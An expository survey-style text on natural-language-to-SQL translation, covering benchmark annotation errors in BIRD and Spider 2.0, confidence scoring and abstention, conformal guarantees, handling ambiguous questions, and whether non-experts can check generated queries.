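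The last row matters for a question such as "How many recalled suppliers shipped to us?" If a supplier has changed its name and appears under both the old and new names, SQL will count it twice. In first-order logic, a prover cannot conclude that there are two suppliers unless someone has stated that the names belong to different companies.

Logical forms and SQL also differ in how they handle general rules. If someone added the formula "every subsidiary of a recalled supplier is under recall", a prover would infer recalls that nobody had entered. An SQL query over the recall table would miss them unless its author built the rule into the query or the database.

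A link in a graph joins only two things, such as a supplier and a hospital, so it cannot also include a date. The usual solution is to make the delivery its own node, with links to its sender, receiver and date. Linguists do much the same with verbs. Instead of Shipped(a,2), they write that there is a shipping event e whose sender is a and whose receiver is 2. They can then add "quickly" or "before the outbreak" as a description of e without changing the rest of the formula.

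### Parsing with a theory of the world

In all these designs, the translator produces a query and hands it to whatever holds the facts. An agent may look up some of these facts first, but in the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model, parsing and knowledge belong to a single probability model. Saparov and Mitchell (2021), in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*, describe an imagined process that produces sentences in three steps:

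1. Draw a theory T, a set of logical formulas about the world. Small theories are more probable, and contradictory ones have probability zero.
2. For each sentence, draw a proof that uses statements from T. Its conclusion is a logical form x.
3. Draw an English sentence y that expresses x.

The program is given only the sentences. It looks for a theory that implies all of them, adding assumptions where needed. It then makes many small random changes, such as replacing a separate fact with a general rule that implies it, and tends to keep those that make the theory and its proofs more probable.

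The theory also helps to interpret the next sentence:

P(x | y,T) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x | T)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(y | x) measures how well the words fit the logical form, and P(x | T) measures how well the logical form fits the program's existing theory, T. For example, "the largest state" can mean the state with the largest area or the one with the largest population. If the words fit both readings equally well but the theory makes the area reading nine times as probable, that reading gets a probability of 0.9. Names work in a similar way. The parser turns "Jason" into "something named Jason", and the reasoning part of the program works out which Jason this is.

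This design is attractive because people also use what they know to understand each other, but it is risky for questions. "Did Mercy report the outbreak at Northgate?" may be about an outbreak at Northgate, or about a report that someone made there. If the theory contains no outbreak at Northgate, the program is more likely to choose the second reading. But the officer may be asking because nobody has recorded an outbreak there yet.

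The program's probabilities are also too crude for a world model that has to report them. To answer a question, the program compares the scores of a statement and its negation, and returns "unknown" unless one is more probable by a factor of at least e²⁰⁰⁰. Saparov and Mitchell set the threshold this high to stop the program from accepting both "Bill is a bird" and "Bill is not a bird" by assuming there are two Bills.

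On questions about invented places, the program got 43% right, against 34% for a neural system from 2020, but we can't infer much about current models from such an old comparison. The program could handle passages of more than 100 sentences but not much larger theories, partly because it checks each new assumption for consistency with everything else it treats as true.

Its grammar was another limitation. Saparov and Mitchell wrote the rules by hand, which they call tedious, and the parser could handle only about 80% of the invented-places set. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, Coppola (2026) argues that language models can now take over most of this work. In Coppola's design, a language model resolves ambiguities, such as whether "at Northgate" describes the outbreak or the report, and a grammar then uses fixed rules to turn the result into a formula. Coppola considers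 the grammar necessary because language models did badly when they had to write the full parse themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 got nine out of ten formulas right at the first attempt, which is hard to reconcile with that finding, although the tasks were different. Coppola's grammar produced the correct logical form for all 33 test sentences, but Coppola had developed it by trying sentences and fixing whatever failed, so it could do much worse on other people's questions.

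## How often the translation is wrong

Researchers measure a translator's mistakes with benchmarks, which are collections of questions about databases. Each question has a reference query, written by a person, that counts as the correct translation. On the two hardest of the well-known benchmarks, the best systems now agree with the references on more than 80% of the questions. However, many of the references are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports defects in 52.8% of the questions checked in one benchmark and 62.8% in the other. These errors make a high score weaker evidence that a user will get the right answer.

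### Three ways to compare queries

The strictest test is exact match, which accepts a generated query only if it has the same text or the same clauses as the reference. This rejects many correct translations, because SQL allows several ways of writing the same request. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a small difference, such as an extra `DISTINCT`, sometimes changes the meaning of a query and sometimes doesn't. Comparing the text can't show whether the meaning has changed.

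Most benchmarks report execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. One evaluation program may still accept a result that another rejects, because they treat row order, extra columns and empty results differently. The question itself can also be ambiguous, since "a list of customers" could reasonably contain names, customer numbers or both.

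A bigger problem is that two queries with different meanings can return the same table. Suppose the officer asks, "How many hospitals received goods from a recalled supplier?" and the database contains these rows:

```
recalled:  a
shipped:   (a, 1)  (a, 2)  (b, 2)
```

Here are two candidate parses:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(s.hospital)
FROM recalled AS r JOIN shipped AS s ON s.supplier = r.supplier;

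SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT s.hospital)
FROM recalled AS r JOIN shipped AS s ON s.supplier = r.supplier;
```

The officer asked for a count of hospitals, which requires `DISTINCT`. Without it, the query counts pairs of a recalled supplier and a hospital. Both versions return 2, so both are correct by execution accuracy. If supplier b is also recalled, hospital 2 appears in two pairs, and the query without `DISTINCT` returns 3 while the other still returns 2.

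The remedy is to run both queries on several databases built to include cases where different queries are likely to give different results, such as a hospital with two recalled suppliers, a tie for first place or a missing value. Researchers call this set of databases a test suite. One differing result proves that the queries have different meanings, but however many results match, the queries could still differ on some other database. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) note in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that formally proving correctness is computationally out of reach for many parts of SQL.

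### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Spider, from 2018, has about 10,000 questions on 200 mostly small databases. GPT-4o scored 86.6% on it, so the benchmark no longer separates strong systems well.

BIRD uses larger and messier data. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes its 12,751 questions on 95 databases, which total 33.4 gigabytes and cover subjects from hockey to healthcare. Database values keep their original, often untidy format. Questions can come with a hint about the subject, such as which type of account a loan requires. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96% on the benchmark.

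XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* has 632 problems modeled on the work of a company analyst, and the queries can exceed 100 lines. GPT-4o solved 10.1% of them. Most of the competition is on Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions on databases hosted by Snowflake.

| Benchmark | System | Score (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | GPT-4 | 54.89 | July 2023 |
| BIRD | Distillery with GPT-4o | 71.83 | July 2024 |
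| BIRD, single-model track | Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra training | 76.13 | November 2025 |
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04 | June 2026 |
| BIRD | Best on the leaderboard | 82 | August 2026 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ReFoRCE with o1-preview | 31.26 | 2025 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | ReFoRCE with o3 | 62.89 | 2025 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini | 90.31 | Spring 2026 |

The single-model track excludes elaborate agents but allows a model to write several queries and choose among them by vote. Pourreza and Kubik (2025) describe Google's entry, which scored 76.13, in *A new top score*. Its successor scored 80.04, against about 72.8 for GPT-5.5 and 70.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that by late August, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5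 could score in the mid-80s. They also used expert-checked examples to train a single model that beat the human figure.

### The audit of the reference queries

Jin and Zhu's team examined BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection of 498 distinct questions, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public. First, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on the database for each question, for example to see whether a join duplicated rows, and wrote a report on the reference query.

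Two of the four team members then independently checked every defect the agent reported, and all four discussed any disagreements. They rejected 46 of the agent's 274 reports on BIRD and 9 of its 79 on Spider 2.0. They then looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added the BIRD defects that the company Arcwise had found in an earlier manual audit. In total, 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%) were defective.

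They sorted the defects into four types. The percentages are shares of the defective questions, and one question can have several defects.

| Defect | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | 29% | 49% | A search for weather near a place swaps latitude and longitude |
| The query misreads the data or schema | 58% | 58% | A query about schools also includes school districts |
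| The annotator got the subject wrong | 11% | 12% | Enrolment in "grades 1 through 12" includes kindergarten |
| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | Two different tables have a column for the "doctor's diagnosis" |

"Defective" here includes ambiguous questions whose reference query is one reasonable reading. By a narrower measure, the team had to correct 48 of 100 questions sampled at random from BIRD's full development set, which researchers use for their own tests. In 41 of those, they corrected the reference query itself. The audit could also have missed some defects, because people did not recheck every question the agent had passed, and the agent overlooked 23 of the 161 defects that Arcwise had already found.

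The 62.8% rate for Spider 2.0 describes an old version of the benchmark, so it can't be applied directly to scores from 2026. Jin and Zhu used the reference queries as of 20 August 2025, and XLANG Lab revised these on 29 October. An earlier report on the audit, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* by Jin, Choi and colleagues, found defects in 80 of the 121 questions, using the wording from before XLANG Lab clarified some of them in July 2025.

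The team ran 16 agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the 100 sampled questions before and after correcting the defects. For six questions they also added rows to the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. Twelve agents improved. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which took it from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rankings before and after had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

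With 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance. CHESS's gain is too large for that, and its cause is clear from the individual queries. On 12 questions, CHESS went from wrong to right after the team corrected only the reference query. Its original query had been right on 11 of them. Five of the 12 references lacked a necessary `DISTINCT`, the same mistake as in the hospital example. OpenSearch-SQL had left out `DISTINCT` on four of the same questions, and had been marked right because the annotators had left it out too.

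### What a high score means

When a reference query returns a wrong result, the benchmark marks a correct translation as wrong and one that repeats the annotator's mistake as correct. A system that scores 82% could therefore have a real error rate well below 18% or, less plausibly, above it.

There is some evidence that strong systems are more accurate than their scores suggest. Alrashed and colleagues checked the apparent failures of a strong system on three benchmarks, including Spider and BIRD, and traced more than two-thirds of them to flawed references or other labels. If the same share applied to a system that scores 82%, only about 6 of its 18 apparent failures per hundred questions would be real errors. The full error count would also include wrong queries that were marked correct, but nobody has a good count of those.

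Very high scores are harder to interpret. Seven of the 121 audited Spider 2.0 questions had an unstated requirement that the system delete quotation marks from its output. A system is unlikely to get such a question right unless it has learned the benchmark's conventions. XLANG Lab has published the reference answers to all the questions so that developers can test their own systems, but a developer could also use them to adjust a system until it reproduces those answers, including the mistakes. Publishing the answers doesn't show that any developer has done this, and the October revision may have removed many of the mistakes. Even so, a score of 90.31% on this benchmark is not good evidence that a system would be right nine times out of ten on a hospital's own database.

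The human score of 92.96% on BIRD has the same weakness, since it also measures agreement with the references. A model that scores higher is not necessarily more reliable than a careful analyst.

Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, gave four models 100 BIRD questions twice, once in the original wording and once as an exact description of what the reference query computes. Accuracy was 49–74% with the original wording and 96–100% with the exact description. The exact description also reveals the steps of the query, so unclear wording doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, these models could write almost all of the required queries once they knew precisely what to compute, so most of the remaining difficulty is that questions don't fully specify what the person means.

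### Choices that the model doesn't mention

Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. If a user asks for the average rental price per day, the question allows two calculations. Averaging the films' daily prices, $3 and $1, gives $2.00. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

Xu and colleagues built 204 sets of three requests around choices like this. The requests in each set are identical except that two specify the calculation, one for each reading, and the third leaves it open. If a model can answer both specific requests but gives only one reading for the open request, it evidently could compute the other reading but did not report it.

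The researchers took the kinds of choice from questions that models had failed on existing benchmarks. A language model wrote the requests for 12 real databases, and other checks followed, including a review by two of the researchers. They kept only kinds of choice on which the benchmarks' own reference queries disagree. Applied to the officer's work, the main kinds would look like this:

| Choice | Request | One reading | Another reading |
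|---|---|---|---|
| Level of averaging | The average infection rate in a region | Average the hospitals' rates | Divide all infections by all patients |
| Unit of counting | How many hospitals had a recalled delivery | Count deliveries | Count each hospital once |
| Ties | The supplier with the most recalls | Return one supplier | Return all suppliers tied for first place |
| Cut-off | Hospitals with five infections as the cut-off | Five or more | More than five |
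| Missing values | Average infections per ward | Leave out wards with no report | Count them as zero |

The prompt told the models to state any important assumption and to add SQL for other readings that the request supported. The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. These figures count only the sets where the model had answered both specific requests correctly. Across all the sets, the models mentioned that there was a choice in only 38–70% of their answers. They did worst on the 22 sets about ties, where no model returned both readings more than once.

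The models very rarely flagged ambiguity in requests that were already clear, so excessive caution was not the problem. When a separate first step listed the possible readings and the model then answered each one separately, the share of ambiguous requests for which Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol returned both readings was 63 percentage points higher than for a system that gives a single answer.

Since the researchers designed every set to contain a choice, these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would run into one. BIRD gives a rough idea, since switching to another reading of an open choice changes the answer for 156 of its 1,534 development questions, about one in ten. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts rows of the joined tables and returns 2,260, but only 55 different accounts are involved.

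Xu and colleagues treat both numbers as answers to an open question. This seems generous, because someone who asks "how many accounts" presumably wants to count accounts. Jin and Zhu would call the missing `DISTINCT` an error. Whether a reference is wrong or just an unusual reading is partly a matter of judgement, and the two studies' figures depend on how each team judged such cases.

Conventions also differ between benchmarks. When a question asks for the largest or smallest item, over 90% of the reference queries that the makers of BIRD and Spider wrote themselves return a single row, even if there is a tie. Spider also includes questions from older collections on US geography and restaurants, where only 21 of the 247 reference queries for such questions do this. Always returning a single row can therefore raise a model's score on one set of questions and lower it on another. On 79 BIRD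 questions that the researchers confirmed had two valid readings, accepting either raised the models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

### Which errors people notice

The number of errors a user doesn't notice matters more than the total number. The table lists errors from easiest to hardest to notice.

| What went wrong | What the user sees | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't run | An error message | Anyone |
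| The result has the wrong form or an absurd size | Customer numbers instead of names, or 2,260 accounts at a bank with 300 | Someone who knows the data a little |
| A condition, join or date range is wrong | A plausible number | Someone who reads the SQL or has the figure from another source |
| The model chose a reading that the user didn't intend | A plausible number, which is correct for the other reading | Someone who knows that there was a choice |
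| The query is wrong but returns the right result for now | The right number | Nobody, until the data change |

A small mistake in a query can produce a wrong number that looks plausible. In Spider 2.0, four reference queries converted the last day of a period into a time, which the database set to midnight at the start of that day, so the queries dropped almost everything that happened on the last day. In a monthly total, the loss would be about 3%, which few people would question.

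Constrained decoding and repairs after error messages mainly remove the errors at the top of the table, so most remaining errors are silent. Alrashed and colleagues built automatic checks that caught 64% of a strong system's wrong queries, which would let the system decline to answer in those cases. But such checks detect incorrect SQL, and a query that correctly computes an unintended reading of the question will usually pass.

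Unstated choices can also have large consequences outside databases. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study that found that economies with high public debt shrank by 0.1% a year. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Counting each year equally and correcting some errors in the data changed the result for the same economies to growth of 2.2% a year.

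## Confidence, abstention and averaging over several translations

Most translation mistakes are silent, but a user could tolerate them if each query came with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. The officer could check the doubtful queries by hand, or the system could abstain, declining to answer when its confidence is too low. The estimate has to reflect both the chance that the model wrote the wrong SQL and the chance that the sentence has more than one meaning, and confidence scores handle the first better than the second.

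### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with the query. Another method uses the probabilities of the tokens in the query. Suppose the model gave 39 of a query's 40 tokens a probability of 0.99, but gave the remaining one, a choice between the tables `shipped` and `ordered`, only 0.3. The average is about 0.97, so high that the doubtful choice goes unnoticed. The product drops to about 0.20 because of that choice, but it shrinks with every extra token, so long queries get low scores even when nothing in them is doubtful.

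Many tokens in a SQL query don't affect whether it is correct. When estimating confidence, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, therefore ignore spaces and optional keywords, and add together the probabilities of equivalent spellings such as `select` and `SELECT`. They call the result SQL-aware confidence.

A third method needs no access to token probabilities. The system samples, say, 50 queries for the same question, runs them all and groups those that return the same result. If 40 of the 50 return the same result, the confidence in that result is 0.8.

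These raw scores are seldom usable as probabilities, so developers rescale them. They take queries that they know to be right or wrong and fit a curve that turns a score s into a probability. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

P(right | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s))

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. Rescaling can also use sub-clause frequencies, which measure how often each part of a query recurs across the samples. If 50 samples return several different results but all contain the same `JOIN`, the uncertainty is probably elsewhere in the query.

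### How good the scores are

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, queries with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the queries into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its queries that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of queries in each bin. If 100 queries all have a confidence of 0.9 and 70 are right, the error is 20 percentage points.

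Changing all 100 scores to 0.7 would reduce the error to zero, but the scores would then be useless for telling right queries from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right query has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative scores have an AUROC of 50%.

The table gives Entezari Maleki and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

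| Method | Spider: AUROC | Spider: calibration error | BIRD: AUROC | BIRD: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL-aware tokens, product | 79.9 | 14.1 | 81.4 | 18.2 |
| SQL-aware tokens, average | 68.9 | 21.8 | 83.1 | 10.0 |
| All tokens, product | 77.2 | 17.2 | 72.4 | 24.0 |
| Agreement among samples, by result | 71.8 | 17.2 | 76.3 | 20.7 |
| Confidence the model states | 56.1 | 25.4 | 58.4 | 52.0 |

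The product of the token probabilities works best on Spider's short queries and their average on BIRD's longer ones, so a developer has to know roughly what kind of query to expect. The model's stated confidence was barely better than guessing. Results were similar for the other three models in the comparison, but all four are old. Potash found that current models state fairly coherent probabilities, so their stated confidence in a query may also have improved.

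Token probabilities can be useless as a measure of confidence in a model that has had extra training for the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, trained a model for schema linking, which means picking the tables and columns a query needs. Its token probabilities were close to 1 whether or not it picked the right ones. Their system instead checks the network's internal values for signs of error, and if it finds any, it abstains or asks the user which table is meant. More than 90% of the wrong outputs went wrong at only one or two tokens, so a user would rarely have to step in more than twice.

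### What abstention costs

A system can avoid every mistake by never answering, so the correct answers it withholds matter as much as the errors it catches. Somov and Tutubalina (2025) measured both in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*. On a corrected version of Spider, abstention caught 98% of the wrong queries from a GPT-based system, but it also blocked so many correct ones that the share of questions answered correctly fell from 77% to 19%.

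Results were better on a set of questions about hospital records that included some the database could not answer. With the older model T5-3B, abstention caught 92% of the errors, and the share of correct answers fell only from 71% to 63%. But the scores detected unanswerable questions better than wrong queries for answerable ones, so an officer would be less likely to get a warning about a faulty `JOIN`.

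The threshold in such systems is often a matter of trial and error. Conformal risk control instead derives it from a limit on wrong answers, α, that the user chooses. It needs a calibration set of n questions for which someone has already judged the system's answers. For any threshold λ, let R(λ) be the share of these n questions that the system would answer, because its confidence is at least λ, and get wrong. The method picks the lowest λ for which

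n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next, unseen question as a wrong answer. With 254 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the formula allows at most 24 wrong answers among them. If no threshold satisfies the formula, the system answers no questions.

In return, the expected rate of wrong answers on new questions is at most α, whatever model or confidence score the system uses. This guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, applies only if the new questions and the calibration questions could have been drawn at random from the same pool. So a hospital can't rely on a certificate that a vendor calibrated on other companies' databases.

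The rate also covers all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers half of the questions and gets 10% of the total wrong meets a 10% limit, although one in five of its answers is wrong. A strict limit forces a weak system to decline often. If a system would get 26% of questions wrong if it answered them all, any method that guarantees the 10% limit must decline at least (0.26 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 18%, of them.

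### A 10% limit and a 20% error rate

The guarantee is mathematical, but it depends on correctly judging which calibration answers were wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested what happens when a program makes that judgement. They ran four models specialised in SQL on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped them by result, answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share as its confidence. The researchers used half of the questions to set the threshold for a 10% limit and the other half to test it.

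The program checked answers both by the usual comparison with the reference query on the benchmark's single database and with a test suite of 25 to 60 databases per schema. Two SQL experts then judged all 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models. They had to run the queries, and they saw neither the reference queries nor the program's results. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was correct in 97.9% of cases.

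The table shows the rate of wrong answers when the threshold came from the usual single database.

| Who judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Both rates in the first row are just under 10%, so the method stayed within its promised limit. But that limit applied only to how often an answer differed from the reference query's result on one database, which is a poor measure of how often the answer was wrong.

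Testing on a single database missed a common mistake, grouping rows by name instead of by identifier, which changes the result only when two people or places share a name. The test suite catches many such cases, but both automatic methods depend on the reference queries, which are often wrong. One question is which car model saves the most petrol. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns a Citroën. A system that converted them to numbers and returned a Mazda was marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query.

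The program therefore accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. Of the answers the test suite accepted, the experts judged 17.7% wrong for XiYan-32B and 15.1% for Kwai-32B. Of those it rejected, they judged only about 37% wrong for either model. This is why the stricter test gave too low an error rate for one model and too high a rate for the other. Setting the threshold with the test suite reduced the expert-judged error rate by less than five percentage points, mainly because the system then declined more questions.

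Liu and colleagues tried six confidence scores, and none solved the problem. With each one, the system still answered most of the questions on which its answer passed the check on the single database but failed the test suite.

The experts found some questions too vague to judge, and the figures of 20.0% and 17.2% use the test suite's result for those. Handling them in other ways changed the gap between the guaranteed and actual rates, but the actual rate was always higher. To get a reliable certificate, a hospital needs a few hundred questions of its own with human-checked answers.

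### Averaging over readings

When a sentence has two meanings, a system can also keep both candidate parses, answer each and average the results:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(parse | question) · P(answer | parse)

This is the law of total probability again, with the sum running over the candidate parses. In the officer's question, "a recalled supplier" could be one that is under recall now or one that was under recall when it shipped. Suppose the first reading has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The answer to the first is 0.208, the unrounded form of the 0.21 given earlier, and suppose the answer to the second is 0.05. The average is

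0.7 × 0.208 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16

The formula assumes that the wording is evidence only about what the officer meant. If officers tend to ask this question after hearing of a suspicious delivery, the question is also evidence about the world, and the answer should be higher.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights to the possible translations of an ambiguous robot instruction. For example, "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" may mean that the robot has to avoid A in either case, or only on the way to C. The parser keeps several grammatical analyses, turns each into a formula, adds up the scores of analyses that lead to the same formula, and divides each sum by the total. The resulting weights sum to 1, but they measure how well the grammar supports each reading, which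 may differ from how often people mean it. A reading that the parser never found gets no weight.

The average is useful when someone has to act and nobody can ask what the officer meant. Suppose a night-time system must decide whether to hold a delivery. Holding it carries a loss of 1, and letting it through carries a loss of 10 if the statement the officer had in mind is true. The expected loss from letting it through is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the system should hold it. If the system had used only the second reading, the expected loss would have been 0.5, and it would have let the delivery through.

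This works because the loss is the same under both readings. If a supplier that shipped during a recall would cause a loss of 60, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.208 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 60, or about 2.4. The average of 0.16 is not enough to calculate this, so a system should keep the separate answers even if it also reports the average.

For an officer who wants to know a fact, the average of 0.16 is not the answer to either reading of the question. The problem is worse when the readings' probabilities are further apart. If two equally weighted readings have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, which looks like inconclusive evidence even though one word of clarification would settle the matter.

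### Whether models give weight to every reading

A convenient way to get the weights is to sample many queries from the language model and count how often each reading appears. This works only if the model spreads its probability over the readings that people actually have.

*Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models produce both readings of an ambiguous sentence. Its dataset, AmP, contains five kinds of ambiguity, such as the one in "the boy saw the man with the telescope", where either of them may have the telescope. The prompt showed the model how to translate each part of such a sentence but contained no ambiguous examples. In 28 of the 35 combinations of model and kind of ambiguity, the model's five most probable outputs never included both readings. The highest rate for any combination was 15%.

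People varied much more than the model in this comparison. Three annotators chose between the readings of 80 sentences and disagreed on 38 of them. Their preferences depended on the words in the sentence, while the model often gave all sentences of one kind the same extreme probability.

However, when the prompt contained examples of both readings, several models produced each reading about as often as it appeared in the examples. So models can represent more than one meaning, but whoever chooses the examples sets the proportions.

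Those models are now very old, but the finding still held for a newer one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, found that the model recovered the different readings of an ambiguous request only when trained to do so, not when they sampled several answers or changed the prompt format. This limits what agreement among samples can show. If the model translates "recalled" as "under recall now" in 48 of 50 queries, the confidence is 0.96, even if half of all officers would intend the other meaning.

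### Listing the readings or asking the user

Instead of an average, the system could tell the officer that the probability is 0.21 if the question means suppliers under recall now and 0.05 if it means suppliers under recall when they shipped. The officer then learns that the question is ambiguous and can pick the intended meaning.

Saparina and Lapata trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to answer in this way. They rewarded it for covering all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for not adding extra answers to clear ones. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous database questions, it found every valid answer 74% of the time. A model almost 60 times as large, told to look for ambiguity but not trained this way, did so only 18% of the time. On a different set with more realistic databases, the small model's rate fell to 49%.

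Listing several readings can clutter the output. About a quarter of the small model's answers to unambiguous questions did not match the correct one. Saparina and Lapata limit the list to five readings and suggest asking the user when there are more. For example, three unclear words with two meanings each give eight combinations, but the user can settle them by answering only three questions.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can ask clarifying questions. It takes clear database tasks and makes them ambiguous, for example by writing "elderly people" without an age or by deleting a definition that the task depends on. A language model plays the user. It classifies each question and answers only legitimate requests for clarification, so that the system under test can't simply ask for the solution. The benchmark limits the number of questions because real users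 lose patience.

GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the 600 tasks when it had to follow a fixed conversation pattern, and 17% when it could decide when to ask questions and when to explore the database. Each task also has a follow-up part, and some require changes to the database, so poor questions don't account for all of the failures.

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of asking clarifying questions by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on 171 tasks that it could solve when given all the clarifications. Its accuracy was 22.8% without questions and 74.3% when it could ask any number. It still asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities in an average task, so some of its correct answers depended on lucky guesses.

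Telling the model to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but nearly half of the questions were unimportant or ones the user couldn't answer. When the researchers told it to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers it often became confident and dropped the rest. They put the planned questions on a list outside the model and blocked the final query until the model had asked or explicitly deleted each one. The share of ambiguities it asked about rose from 80.8% to 87.5%.

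The simulated user always has a definite answer to the important questions, whereas a real officer may first have to work one out. Getting the officer to do that may be the most useful result of asking, but a test with a simulated user can't measure it.

### Bounding the meaning

Sometimes a system can give a safe answer without settling on one reading. A formula is sufficient for the intended statement if the statement is true whenever the formula is. It is necessary if the formula is true whenever the statement is. If S is sufficient, N is necessary and M is what the person meant, then

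P(S) ≤ P(M) ≤ P(N)

Suppose that no recall in the officer's data has ever ended. A supplier that was under recall when it shipped is then still under recall, so the second reading implies the first. Whichever reading the officer meant, the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.208, and nobody has to guess how to weight the two. The ambiguity makes no difference if the hospital acts only above 0.3, but if it acts above 0.1, the officer has to say which reading is right.

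*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) presents a way to find such formulas for security rules. In one example, a language model proposes several translations of "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The strictest require two-way certificates plus either a signed token or an approved network address, a weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials. A solver works out which translations imply which others and arranges them in an entailment graph, with stricter ones above weaker ones.

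To find a sufficient formula, the system starts with a strict candidate that guarantees the rule and weakens it one step at a time. At each step, it queries a language model only about the difference between the two neighbouring candidates. Moving from "certificates and a token" to "certificates" lets in requests that have a certificate but no token, so the question is whether those requests still count as authenticated. If not, the search stops. A similar search from weak to strong finds the strongest necessary formula.

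Acar and Goldweber call the cases between the two results the ambiguity residue. The residue is itself a formula, so it can be used to identify exactly what to ask the user. For the officer, it covers situations in which some supplier now under recall shipped to a hospital with an outbreak, but no supplier shipped to such a hospital while under recall. The useful question is whether a shipment counts if the supplier was not under recall at the time.

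Experts reviewed the method on 20 security rules and found every selected formula safe for its purpose. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in 25% of the cases, and letting a language model pick the translation most consistent with the rest did so in 10%. When the researchers removed the graph but kept the language model's checks, the model had to compare each whole formula with the sentence. It chose an unsafe formula in 25% of the cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%.

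The mathematical guarantee holds only if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. If it wrongly rejects one, the bounds are wider than necessary but still correct. In a larger test on 152 statements, the researchers found three unsafe selections. There may have been more, because they inspected only the cases another language model had flagged.

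## Whether non-experts can check that a query matches what they meant

Even if a system asks clarifying questions or puts bounds on the meaning, someone has to decide whether to trust the query, usually the person who asked. The infection-control officer typed a question in English because they can't write SQL, and now has to approve a dozen lines of it. Approving a query takes less work than writing one, but the officer still has to work out what the query does and notice any difference from what they meant.

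### How often people miss a wrong query

Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people, half of them beginners, task descriptions and complicated queries that ran but didn't do the tasks described. The participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for three of their four tasks. They finished 32 of the 43 tasks they attempted with ChatGPT, but 9 of the 32 finished queries were still wrong. Their median trust in the model's answers was 6 out of 7.

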